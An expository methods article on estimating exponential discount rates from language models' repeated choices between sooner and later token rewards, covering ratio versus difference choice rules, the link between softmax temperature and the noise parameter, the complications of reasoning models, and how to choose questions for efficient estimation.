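# Estimating discount rates from language-model choices with a discounted random utility model

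## Discount rates, noisy choices and sampled answers

An intertemporal choice is a choice between outcomes that differ in both size and timing, such as a small payment soon and a larger one later. Economists and psychologists use these choices to measure how steeply people discount the future, and researchers now give the same choices to large language models. They use the answers to estimate a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a reward loses value as it is delayed.

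Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a set of these questions. One question offered a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month (the sooner option) and 1,500 tokens in thirteen months (the later option). The tokens are an invented currency, so the study needed no currency conversion across its 22 languages. The later reward is 50% larger and comes twelve months after the sooner one, so waiting earns 50% a year, which is the offered rate.

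A single answer to this question gives little information about a discount rate. Asked a hundred times, each in a fresh conversation, the model might choose the sooner option 70 times and the later one 30 times. That split depends on both the discount rate and how closely the model's choices follow the value of the options, and the two effects can't be separated using answers to only one question.

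### Constant and falling discount rates

Economists usually start from exponential discounting, in which every year of delay takes away the same proportion of a reward's value. If δ is the discount rate and a reward r arrives in t months, its value today is

value = r / (1 + δ)^(t/12)

The discount factor, 1/(1 + δ), is the fraction of value left after a one-year delay. In Goli and Singh's example, a discount rate of 200% makes a dollar a year away worth 33 cents now. The factor falls as the rate rises, so a patient chooser has a low rate and a high factor. Many papers use δ for the factor instead of the rate. In those papers, a δ of 0.9 means a rate of about 11%, whereas here it would mean a rate of 90%.

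Applied to the opening question, the formula gives these values in today's tokens:

| Discount rate | Discount factor | 1,000 tokens in 1 month | 1,500 tokens in 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 985 | 1,231 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 967 | 967 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 944 | 708 |

The two options are worth the same when the discount rate equals the offered rate, which is 50% here. The later option is worth more at lower discount rates, and the sooner option is worth more at higher ones.

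Paul Samuelson proposed the exponential model in 1937, though he openly doubted whether it described anyone's behavior. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) recounts that the model spread because it was simple and resembled the familiar compound interest formula. The review also distinguishes two ideas that are both called "impatience". Time discounting covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will ever arrive. Time preference is only the preference for having the same satisfaction sooner. A discount rate computed from choices between sums of money measures time discounting.

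The main rival is hyperbolic discounting, in which the yearly rate falls as the delay grows. In its most common form, with T the delay in years and k a constant,

value = r / (1 + kT)

When δ and k are both 0.5, the exponential and hyperbolic formulas both value 1,000 tokens received in one year at 667 tokens today. If the delay is ten years, the exponential formula gives 17 tokens and the hyperbolic formula gives 167. The hyperbolic value is equivalent to discounting at a constant rate of about 20% a year.

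Human data often look more like the second curve. In 1981, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need in a month, a year or ten years to match $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which Frederick and colleagues convert to yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. They use continuous compounding; under the definition of δ above, the one-year rate is 233%. People also reverse their preferences. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. No constant rate can produce both choices, because under exponential discounting only the gap between the dates matters, and it is one day in each case. A hyperbolic chooser with a k of 0.2 per day would make both choices. Tomorrow's $110 is worth about $92 today, less than $100 now, but $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28, more than the $14.29 value of $100 in 30 days.

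The case for hyperbolic discounting is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Daniel Read found in 2001 that people discounted a 24-month interval less when it was whole than when it was divided into three eight-month intervals, and that they discounted the three at about the same rate. The rate may therefore depend on the length of the interval people judge, not on how far away it is. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues call it an open question whether the hyperbolic form fits language models at all.

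Goli and Singh used the exponential form, with the same δ for all delays. If a model's discount rate falls as the delay gets longer, the fitted δ is a kind of average, and it will change with the delays the experimenter chooses.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer in small units of text, which are also called tokens and have nothing to do with the invented currency. For each next token the model computes a score, or logit, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of items. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

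probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the sampling temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out a trap for readers who come from economics, where "logit" refers to a model of choice probabilities. In machine learning the logits are the raw scores, before any probability exists.

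Temperature controls how widely probability spreads across the possible tokens. In a worked example by Hydari and Iqbal, with four tokens whose scores stay fixed, the leading token has a probability of 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.64 at 1 and 0.45 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 1, and software that accepts a setting of 0 generally picks the token with the highest score each time.

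Goli and Singh told the models to reply with only "(1)" or "(2)", so the choice depends almost entirely on one digit. They left the temperature at its default of 1. Suppose the digit for the later option has a probability of 30% at this setting. With the same scores, the expected number of later choices in a hundred would fall to 16 at a temperature of 0.5 and rise to 40 at a temperature of 2. The temperature affects the margin between the options but not which one is more likely. A hundred answers at temperature 0 would show which option is more likely, but not by how much.

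Sampling is the clearest source of variation, but Hydari and Iqbal list others. These include the numerical precision of the computation and the mix of requests that a provider's servers process together, which can slightly change the probabilities before any token is drawn.

Experimenters have also lost some control over the temperature. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message saying that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that requests that set the temperature can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5. The same notes list adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model can write out reasoning before it answers, as always on in Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. When a model reasons first, randomness enters throughout the text it generates, and the final digit may be nearly certain by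 the time the model reaches it.

### Why the share of later choices is not patience

The share of choices in which a model takes the later option depends on the rates offered as well as on the model's patience. A model that takes the later option 40 times in a hundred may look more patient than one that takes it 20 times only because it was offered higher rates. Goli and Singh used seven offered rates: 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% and 200%. A chooser with a discount rate of 60% who never makes a mistake would turn down the first four and accept the last three, for a share of 43%. With the same discount rate, the chooser's share would be zero if the top three rates were dropped and 100% if only those three were offered.

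Experiments on people avoid this problem by varying the offer to find where the choice changes. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, describes the standard design in economics, the choice list, which holds the sooner reward fixed and raises the later one in steps. Almost everyone takes the sooner reward when the two are equal, and more patient people switch earlier as the later reward grows. Each person's switching point gives a discount rate. A language model whose answers vary has no single switching point, but it may have a break-even rate, the offered rate at which it picks each option half the time.

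A model may also have no discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered language models a smaller sum today or a larger one later, and reported the share of later choices for each combination of delay and premium. If a model discounts, that share should rise with the premium and fall with the delay. For most of the models, including several that reason before answering, the fitted shares did not follow that pattern. One can always compute an average share from such answers, but it would be hard to say what it measures.

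### Two unknowns and the idea of likelihood

A discounted random utility model deals with both difficulties by assigning a probability to each choice. The probability of choosing an option rises with its discounted value, and a second unknown, the noise parameter μ, sets how weakly the probability responds to that value. When μ is near 0, the language model almost always chooses the option with the higher discounted value. As μ grows, its choices approach a coin toss.

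With two unknowns, the 30 later choices in a hundred from the opening question are ambiguous. Under the ratio rule, the version of the model in which choice probabilities depend on the ratio of the two discounted values, very different choosers predict exactly that split. They part company once the later reward goes up to 2,000 tokens, an offered rate of 100%:

| Discount rate δ | Noise parameter μ | Later choices at 1,500 tokens | Later choices at 2,000 tokens |
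|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.076 | 30% | 95% |
| 100% | 0.340 | 30% | 50% |
| 200% | 0.818 | 30% | 38% |

A hundred answers to the opening question show that the sooner option is chosen more often, so the discount rate is above 50% if the discounted random utility model is right. Estimating how far above 50% it is requires a second question with a different offered rate.

We can compare such candidates by their likelihood, which is the probability of getting exactly the recorded answers if the candidate were true. Suppose three of ten answers to one question are for the later option. If the probability of a later choice is 0.3, the likelihood is 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.0022. If every choice is a coin toss, it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010. The first candidate makes the recorded answers a little more than twice as probable, which is weak evidence for it. With 30 later choices in a hundred answers,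 the same comparison favours it by about 3,700 to one.

These products soon become tiny, so in practice one adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which leaves the ranking of candidates unchanged. A candidate's likelihood measures only how well it accounts for the data relative to other candidates, not the probability that it is true.

The same arithmetic works across questions. Suppose that 50 of a hundred answers to the 2,000-token question are for the later option. All three candidates in the table fit the answers to the first question equally well, so only the second question distinguishes them. A discount rate of 100% with a μ of 0.340 makes the new answers about 21 times as probable as a rate of 200% with a μ of 0.818 does. The new answers rule out the 60% candidate, which predicted 95 later choices.

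Maximum-likelihood estimation extends this comparison to every possible pair of the yearly discount rate δ and the noise parameter μ, and keeps the pair with the highest likelihood. Each estimate has a margin of uncertainty, which is wide when many other pairs fit the answers almost as well. Goli and Singh took the model from work on human subjects by Holt and Laury (2002) and Andersen and colleagues (2008), and appear to be the first to apply it to a language model. They fitted it only to GPT-4, because GPT-3.5's choices did not respond to the offered rate.

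## How two dated rewards become a choice probability

Turning a question into a probability takes two steps: discount each reward to its value today, then compare the two values. Let r1 be the sooner reward, which arrives after t1 months, and r2 the later reward, which arrives after t2 months. The delay between them is d = t2 − t1. The exponential formula gives their values today:

V1 = r1 / (1 + δ)^(t1/12)

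V2 = r2 / (1 + δ)^(t2/12)

The ratio rule converts these values into the probability of choosing the sooner option:

P(sooner) = V1^(1/μ) / (V1^(1/μ) + V2^(1/μ))

The later option has the remaining probability. When the noise parameter μ is 1, each option's probability is its share of the total value, so an option worth 600 tokens today has a 60% chance of being chosen over one worth 400. A smaller μ raises both values to a higher power, which favors the better option more strongly. At a μ of 0.5, the rule squares both values, and the better option's probability rises to 69%.

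### The log-odds and the break-even rate

The formula is easier to read as log-odds, the logarithm of P(later) divided by P(sooner). Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels and leaves (V2/V1)^(1/μ). Taking the logarithm and inserting the two values gives

log-odds = (1/μ) × [ln(r2/r1) − (d/12) × ln(1 + δ)]

The term ln(r2/r1) measures how much larger the later reward is, and (d/12) × ln(1 + δ) measures how much value the extra wait takes away. If the bracket is positive, the later option is the more likely choice. The noise parameter scales the bracket but can't change its sign.

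Neither the date of the sooner reward nor the size of the currency unit appears in this expression, so delaying both rewards by a year or multiplying both amounts by ten does not change the probabilities. Goli and Singh use d for the gap between the two dates when they build the questions, but for the wait from today when they define value. This inconsistency is harmless because the sooner date cancels under the ratio rule, so both readings give the same probabilities.

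Goli and Singh computed each later reward from an offered rate i, with r2 = r1 × (1 + i)^(d/12). Then ln(r2/r1) equals (d/12) × ln(1 + i), and the log-odds become

log-odds = (d / 12μ) × [ln(1 + i) − ln(1 + δ)]

This is zero when i equals δ, whatever the delay or noise, so the break-even rate is the discount rate. If a language model's choices split evenly at different offered rates for short and long delays, as they would under hyperbolic discounting, no single δ can describe them.

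Away from the break-even rate the delay matters a good deal. Take a discount rate of 100%, a μ of 0.5 and an offered rate of 200%. The difference between ln 3 and ln 2 is 0.405. At a delay of 12 months the formula multiplies it by 2, which gives log-odds of 0.81 and a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.81)), or 0.69, for the later option. The same calculation for other delays and offered rates gives these probabilities of choosing the later option:

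| Offered rate | 1-month delay | 12-month delay | 36-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200% | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

A yearly rate makes little difference over one month. At 200% a year, waiting one month adds 95 tokens to 1,000, while waiting three years adds 26,000. The choices in the one-month column are therefore close to 50/50, even though the chooser has a definite discount rate and only moderate noise.

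In the table, the log-odds at 36 months are exactly three times the log-odds at 12 months for each offered rate. The rule requires this pattern, but a language model's answers may not follow it.

### What happens when the noise is very small or very large

In the 12-month question at 200%, a chooser with a discount rate of 100% values the later option at 1.5 times the sooner one. The probability of choosing the later option is 0.98 when μ is 0.1, 0.60 when μ is 1 and 0.52 when μ is 5.

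As μ approaches 0, the factor 1/μ grows without limit, so the probability of choosing the option with the higher discounted value approaches 1, however small the difference. Only an exact tie stays at 50%. As μ goes to infinity, the log-odds shrink to 0, and the choices carry no information about δ.

The two parameters can also grow together. If μ goes to infinity while ln(1 + δ)/μ stays at a constant c, the reward term disappears and the log-odds approach −c × d/12. Such a chooser ignores the amounts and avoids waiting. This is close to how Goli and Singh describe GPT-3.5, whose choices depended on the delay and not on the rewards. The ratio rule can fit such choices only as both δ and μ go to infinity, so a numerical search for the best pair would return large values that don't measure a discount rate.

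### From Luce to dated payments

The ratio comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. As Decision Science News explains it, if every alternative has a positive strength, the probability of selecting one of them is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. Luce derived this from a choice axiom, which implies that the relative odds of two options don't depend on which other options are available. The axiom doesn't include a method for computing the strengths.

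Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people a list of ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of each lottery's higher prize rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last, so at some row a person should switch from safe to risky. The share choosing the safe lottery fell gradually down the list, whereas it would have dropped at a single row if everyone had the same attitude to risk and made no errors.

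To account for this, Holt and Laury used each lottery's expected utility as its strength and, "following Luce (1959)", raised it to the power 1/μ. They wrote that the noise might reflect errors or unmodeled differences between people. They also needed the noise parameter μ to interpret their main result, that people became more cautious when the prizes grew, because without it they couldn't distinguish greater caution from less noise.

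Their estimate of μ was 0.134. At that value, a person would choose an option with 10% more utility than the alternative about 67% of the time. When they left out people who had switched back to the safe lottery after choosing the risky one, the estimate fell to 0.110.

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues extended this work to dated payments in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences* (2008). They measured attitudes to risk and time together in a sample of Danish adults and estimated both by maximum likelihood. Because the participants were generally risk averse, the estimated discount rates were significantly lower than in earlier studies.

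Goli and Singh adopted the noise rule but not the treatment of risk. Their formula still uses the symbol for expected utility, but it stands for the discounted reward itself. They treat 2,000 tokens as exactly twice as good as 1,000, which affects the estimate of δ if a model's choices follow a curved utility function instead.

### Ratios or differences

Many studies of human choice use the difference rule, in which the gap between the two values takes the place of their ratio:

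P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V2 − V1)/μ))

Economists call the difference rule a logit and often call the ratio rule the Luce rule, but both satisfy Luce's axiom, so the axiom can't be used to decide which is better. The ratio rule uses V^(1/μ) as the strength of an option, and the difference rule uses e^(V/μ). Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that every logistic regression on choice data assumes Luce's rule.

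One difference is that μ is an amount of money under the difference rule, so its size depends on the currency unit. Pennesi (2021), in *Intertemporal discrete choice*, discusses data that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen collected in Vietnam, with rewards of 30,000 to 300,000 dong. Under exponential discounting, the fitted sensitivity, which corresponds to 1/μ, was 0.00000626. If the researchers had counted in thousands of dong, it would have been 0.00626.

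Converting units between the two rules is easy, but the rules predict different behavior. Under the difference rule, choices between 1,000 and 3,000 tokens are less noisy than choices between 10 and 30 tokens on the same dates, while under the ratio rule they are equally noisy. The ratio rule seems the safer starting point for an invented currency with no prices attached, though a researcher could check by asking the same questions with all the rewards multiplied by a hundred.

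#### A higher discount rate can look like patience

Apesteguia and Ballester (2014), in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Time Preferences*, found a more serious problem. Under the difference rule, raising the discount rate can make the later option more likely. Consider 1,000 tokens in 12 months against 3,000 tokens in 24 months. The table uses a μ of 50 tokens for the difference rule and 0.5 for the ratio rule:

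| Discount rate δ | V2 − V1 | Later option, difference rule | Later option, ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 200% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 500% | −83 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1,900% | −43 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 9,900% | −10 | 0.45 | 0.001 |

Both rules give sensible probabilities up to a discount rate of 500%. At higher rates, both rewards are worth almost nothing today, so the difference between their values shrinks toward zero and the difference rule's choice probability moves back toward 50%. Under that rule, a chooser who cares almost nothing about next year still takes the later option 45% of the time.

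This causes two problems for estimation. First, no discount rate can push the probability of the later option below 0.16 in this example, so fitting a chooser who takes it less often than that would require a smaller μ, whatever the true cause. Second, two discount rates can give the same probability. A δ of 253% and a δ of 1,900% both give a gap of −43, so it would be impossible to distinguish them using answers to this question alone.

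Apesteguia and Ballester prove that under exponential discounting such a turning point exists whenever the sooner reward lies in the future. If the sooner reward is immediate, the problem goes away, because discounting then lowers only the later value. Goli and Singh put their sooner reward one month away to avoid any special pull of immediate payment, so the difference rule would have been exposed to the problem in their design. For two single rewards the turning point is where

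(1 + δ)^(d/12) = (r2/r1) × (t2/t1)

The difference rule starts to cause problems at a δ of about 250% for the 36-month delay with an offered rate of 5%, the lowest such δ among the paper's questions. For a 12-month delay at the same offered rate, the problems start at about 1,265%. The rule would therefore have affected estimates only for very impatient choosers, and mostly in the questions with long delays.

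The ratio rule avoids this because V2/V1 equals (r2/r1)/(1 + δ)^(d/12), which falls as δ rises. A more impatient chooser is therefore always less likely to wait. Apesteguia and Ballester prove the same for hyperbolic discounting.

The guarantee covers only choices between two single payments. Suppose both options also include a payment of 1 today. At a very high discount rate, only today's payment counts, so the two options become equally valuable and the ratio rule also moves back toward choosing each with probability one half. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore call a pair of isolated payments a rather special case, since people usually have other income. Goli and Singh's questions mention no other income, but someone who asks a model to play a person with a salary can't assume that the guarantee still holds.

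#### Two rewards on the same date

Pennesi gives a separate argument for the ratio rule. Suppose a group of people with fixed preferences choose between two different prizes that both arrive today, then choose again with both arriving in three years. Each person should make the same choice both times, since they discount both prizes equally, so the share of people choosing each prize should stay the same.

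When two rewards arrive on the same date, the difference rule makes the choice probability depend on how far away that date is. Suppose a model chooses between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, with an annual discount rate of 100% and a μ of 500 tokens. Under the difference rule, it chooses the larger reward 73% of the time when both arrive today and 53% when both arrive in three years, because discounting has cut the gap from 500 tokens to 62.5. The ratio rule, with a μ of 0.5, gives 69% on both dates. If the model actually chooses the larger reward equally often on every date, the difference rule can match that only with a discount rate of zero, and if the frequency is nearly constant, the rule's estimate of the discount rate is pulled toward zero. Most experiments never offer two rewards on the same date, so researchers can't detect this problem from their data.

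Pennesi then fitted both rules to the 5,340 Vietnamese choices. The exponential discount rate was 0.025 under the ratio rule and 0.021 under the difference rule. The hyperbolic rates were further apart, at 0.076 and 0.046 respectively. The sooner reward was immediate in these questions, so the turning point that Apesteguia and Ballester found can't explain the gap.

Part of the gap could come from the noise parameter, however. Pennesi's ratio-rule formula has no free noise parameter, which amounts to fixing μ at 1, whereas the difference rule had a fitted one. The two rules also fitted the data almost equally well, with an adjusted R² of 0.522 for the ratio rule and 0.515 for the difference rule under exponential discounting. The choice of rule can therefore change the estimated discount rate while barely changing the fit.

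Both rules also share the weakness of predicting that the chooser will sometimes take the smaller reward even when both arrive on the same date. With a μ of 0.5, the ratio rule predicts a choice of 1,000 tokens over 1,500 on the same day 31% of the time. Few people would do that, and a capable language model probably wouldn't either. Pennesi acknowledges that choices under the ratio rule stay random even when there is no trade-off between amount and time. Such questions are easy to ask, and Goli and Singh put some to GPT-3.5. They found that its choices did respond to the rewards when both options had the same timing.

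#### Noise in the discount rate itself

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend a third approach, the random preference model, in which the chooser compares values without error but draws a new discount rate for each choice. The researcher estimates the average and spread of the distribution these rates come from. Under this model, a higher average rate never makes the chooser more likely to take the later option, even when the options consist of several payments, and the chooser never takes the smaller of two rewards on the same date.

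At any one delay, this model and the ratio rule can be impossible to tell apart. Their probabilities match exactly if ln(1 + δ) follows a logistic distribution across choices, which resembles a normal distribution with slightly heavier tails. Their predictions differ when the delay changes. With a randomly drawn rate, the chooser takes the later option whenever the draw is below the offered rate, regardless of the delay. An offer of 200% would then produce the same share of later choices at 1, 12 and 36 months, whereas the ratio rule in the earlier example gives 0.52, 0.69 and 0.92. Comparing shares across delays at one offered rate is an easy way to see which kind of noise a language model's answers resemble.

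#### The case for the difference rule

The difference rule still has some advantages. It handles zero rewards and losses, for which the ratio rule isn't defined, and it is safe when the sooner reward is immediate. It would also describe a model better if the model chose more consistently when more money was at stake. For choices under risk, Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) compared error models of both kinds in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making Under Risk* because they thought the consequences of picking one over another were still unclear.

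For two positive token rewards that both lie in the future, the ratio rule is the better choice because its δ, unlike the difference rule's, means the same thing however impatient the chooser is. This makes δ easier to interpret, but either rule could fit a given language model's answers better.

### What the noise parameter measures in a language model

Holt and Laury could attribute noise to errors or to differences between people. A language model's answers all come from the same model, and most of the variation in them comes from softmax sampling.

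This kind of sampling fits a theory of choice that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In his theory, each option produces an impression equal to a fixed value plus random noise, and a person picks the option whose impression is strongest at that moment. Economists call this a random utility model. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) describes how Holman and Marley showed that Thurstone's theory gives exactly Luce's probabilities for any number of options if the noise follows the double exponential distribution, now usually called the Gumbel distribution.

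Yellott showed that other noise distributions can give the same choice probabilities as the Gumbel when people choose between two options, but that only the Gumbel gives those probabilities when people also choose among three. An experiment that offers people only two options at a time therefore can't establish that their noise is Gumbel.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) state in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that softmax sampling at temperature τ gives exactly the same probabilities as adding τ times an independent Gumbel draw to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. The equivalence holds even if the software never draws the Gumbel noise.

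When the answer is a single digit, two scores decide the choice. Call them z1 for the digit of the sooner option and z2 for the digit of the later one. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic curve, so

log-odds = (z2 − z1) / τ

Some probability may go to other tokens, but leaving those answers out doesn't change the odds between the two digits.

The ratio rule adds an assumption about the scores. Suppose that the gap between them is proportional to the logarithm of the value ratio:

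z2 − z1 = κ × ln(V2/V1)

Here κ says how strongly the model's scores respond to value. Dividing by τ gives log-odds of (κ/τ) × ln(V2/V1). The ratio rule has 1/μ in place of κ/τ, so

μ = τ / κ

A model with a μ of 0.5 at temperature 1 has a κ of 2. If nothing else changes, halving the temperature halves μ and doubling it doubles μ, while δ stays put. For a 12-month delay and a discount rate of 100%, the probabilities of the later option would be:

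| Temperature τ | Noise parameter μ | Offered 50% | Offered 100% | Offered 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The break-even rate is 100% in every row. At a fixed temperature, a large μ means that the language model's scores barely change with the values on offer, not that the model is unusually random. Comparing the μ of two language models makes sense only if both ran at the same temperature.

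Goli and Singh kept the temperature at 1 throughout, so their data can't test this prediction. Repeating the questions at two or three temperatures would test it. If the fitted δ changed with the temperature, the choice model would be wrong in some way, for example because it left out a constant preference for whichever option comes first.

Buchanan and Foster use the same logic for risk. They had twelve language models choose between investments with different average returns and amounts of risk. In their equation for the log-odds, the coefficient on return is κ/τ and the coefficient on risk is −κβ/τ, where β measures risk aversion. Dividing the risk coefficient by the return coefficient cancels κ and τ and leaves −β. The discount rate can be estimated in the same way. In the log-odds of the ratio rule, the coefficient on ln(r2/r1) is 1/μ and the coefficient on d/12 is −ln(1 + δ)/μ. Dividing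 the second by the first cancels the temperature μ and leaves −ln(1 + δ).

Softmax is compatible with both the ratio rule and the difference rule, because it fixes the distribution of the noise but not how scores depend on rewards. If the score gap were proportional to V2 − V1, softmax would give the difference rule, and Buchanan and Foster do assume that scores are linear in utility. But they also require utility to be linear in the preference parameter, to avoid the kind of reversal that Apesteguia and Ballester describe. Discounted value is not linear in δ, but its logarithm, ln r − (t/12) × ln(1 + δ), is linear in ln(1 + δ). The ratio rule therefore meets their requirement, unlike the difference rule with exponential discounting.

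The assumption that κ is the same for every question is weaker. Buchanan and Foster found that models ranked investments consistently, but that adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other. Moving an option to a different position could also change its score. If κ varies in this way between wordings or languages, a single fitted μ mixes several values, even where the break-even rate stays the same.

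### Why the link breaks when the model reasons first

The formula μ = τ/κ applies to a single draw between two digits. Buchanan and Foster accordingly studied only models that answer without reasoning, and limited each answer to one token. When a model writes out its reasoning, the choice depends on the text that it has already produced, as Goli and Singh note about their own step-by-step prompts. The probability of the later option is then an average over all the texts that the model might write:

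P(later) = Σ P(text) × P(later | text)

Temperature affects both factors, and the average of many logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve with a different μ.

A small example shows how far the result can depart from the formula. Suppose a model starts its reasoning from the interest on offer with probability 0.4, from urgent needs with probability 0.3, and from the risk of not being paid with probability 0.3. If it always picks the later option in the first case and the sooner option in the other two, it picks the later option 40% of the time at temperature 1.

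If a single token decides the opening, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the three probabilities before the softmax formula rescales them, and the share of later choices rises to 47%. At 0.25 the share is 61%, and near 0 it approaches 100%, because the interest argument is the most likely single opening. The model thus goes from mostly answering "sooner" to mostly answering "later". Temperature can't cause this reversal when the answer is a single token. In this example it changes the break-even rate, and the fitted δ would change too.

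The mix of arguments can also depend on the question. When Goli and Singh analyzed GPT-4's written reasons, risk and uncertainty made up a larger share as the delay grew, and urgent needs made up a larger share as the offered rate rose. Part of the model's response to delay and reward may therefore come from which argument it happens to write before the final digit.

One can still fit δ and μ to the choices of a reasoning model. But μ then measures how loosely the final answers follow discounted value, combining all sources of variation, and no longer has a known relation to the temperature. The original relation holds only if the reasoning is fixed, as when an experimenter supplies the same reasoning text each time and samples just the final digit. The log-odds are then again the score gap divided by τ, but they reflect the model's preference given that text.

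## Choosing the questions and collecting the answers

Before asking any questions, an experimenter can use the choice rule to calculate how much each one will help estimate the discount rate. This depends heavily on the delay between the two rewards, so it makes sense to choose the delays and rewards before the wording.

### What one answer contributes

Let p be the probability of the later option. A single draw is like the toss of a weighted coin, with variance p(1 − p). That variance is largest at 50% and close to zero when the model almost always gives the same answer. The other ingredient is how far the log-odds move when the discount rate changes. Under the ratio rule, raising ln(1 + δ) by one unit lowers the log-odds by d/12μ. Together these give the information in one draw about ln(1 + δ), with μ held fixed:

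information = p(1 − p) × (d/12μ)²

Information adds up across draws, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. At the break-even rate with a μ of 0.5, the delays compare as follows:

| Delay | Information per draw | Draws for a standard error of 0.1 in ln(1 + δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.007 | 14,400 |
| 6 months | 0.25 | 400 |
| 12 months | 1 | 100 |
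| 36 months | 9 | 11 |

For a discount rate of 100%, a standard error of 0.1 in ln(1 + δ) is about 20 percentage points in δ.

Long delays have the most influence on the fitted δ. Goli and Singh used nine delays, from 1 to 36 months. With equal numbers of draws for each delay at the break-even rate, the 36-month questions would supply 54% of the information and the five delays of six months or less would supply under 3%, so the fitted δ would mostly describe waits of two or three years.

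The advantage of a long delay shrinks as the offered rate moves further from the break-even rate, because the answers become predictable. For a chooser with a discount rate of 100% and a μ of 0.5, a 36-month draw at an offered rate of 400% is less informative than a 12-month one (0.15 against 0.48). Long delays also require very large rewards. At 400% a year, 1,000 tokens become 125,000 after three years, and a model may not treat that as 125 times as good.

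Short delays add little to the estimate of δ, but they are needed to test whether the discount rate is constant. With a one-month delay, the same chooser would take the later option 82% of the time only if it were 2.3 times as large as the sooner one, which is an offered yearly rate of about 2.1 million percent. Because yearly rates look so strange for short delays, it is easier to choose the ratio of the rewards directly than to work from a rate.

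### Which rates to offer

The offered rates must lie on both sides of the break-even rate. If they all lie below it, the estimate of δ depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. Goli and Singh stopped at 200% because earlier studies of people had found discount rates below 100%, and their pooled estimates for GPT-4 came out close to that limit. Newer models may need much lower offers, since *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) estimated rates of 3.8% to 11.4% for sixteen models.

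Questions at the break-even rate are best for estimating δ alone, but they provide no information about μ because the choices split evenly at any noise level. Questions far from break-even are also limited, because they produce nearly identical answers. For two questions at the same delay, with log-odds of −z and +z and equal numbers of draws, the joint precision of the δ and μ estimates rises with z × p(1 − p), which is 0.197 at z = 1, 0.224 at z = 1.54, 0.210 at z = 2 and 0.136 at z = 3.

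The best pair therefore has later-choice probabilities of 0.176 and 0.824, with half of the draws at each (Atkinson and Woods, 2015, *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*). This "D-optimal" design makes the joint confidence region for the two parameters as small as possible. It estimates δ less precisely than a break-even design would, because each draw gives only 58% as much information about δ as a break-even draw at the same delay. An experimenter interested only in δ would do better to stay near break-even, as Buchanan and Foster recommend for their risk-aversion parameter.

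Finding these questions requires a guess at the parameters. Atkinson and Woods calculate how efficient a design remains when its assumed slope is wrong but its center is right. In terms of μ, assuming half the true value leaves 75% efficiency, assuming twice the true value leaves 58%, and assuming four times the true value leaves 6%. At 6% efficiency, the experiment needs about seventeen times as many draws for the same precision. When in doubt, it is safer to assume too little noise and place the questions closer together.

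The best two points also depend on the shape of the curve. In a worked example, *The Statistical Compass* (2026) shows that they move when an asymmetric curve replaces the logistic one. It recommends repeating the calculation under other plausible assumptions.

### A small grid in two rounds

The usual remedy for an uncertain guess is to collect the data in stages. Buchanan and Foster suggest a broad first wave of questions, then a second wave concentrated where choices in the first were closest.

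Suppose an experimenter starts with two delays and four widely spaced rates, and asks each question 20 times. A model with a discount rate of 100% and a μ of 0.5 would give about this many later choices:

| Offered rate | 12-month delay | 36-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 20% | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 100% | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 400% | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

These 160 answers put the break-even rate somewhere around 100% and give a rough value for μ. The second round can then use seven better-placed questions, each with a sooner reward of 1,000 tokens:

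| Delay | Later reward | Offered rate | Expected later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 3,700 | 55% | 18% |
| 36 months | 8,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 36 months | 17,300 | 159% | 82% |
| 12 months | 2,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 12 months | 4,330 | 333% | 82% |
| 3 months | 1,189 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 months | 2,570 | about 4,300% | 82% |

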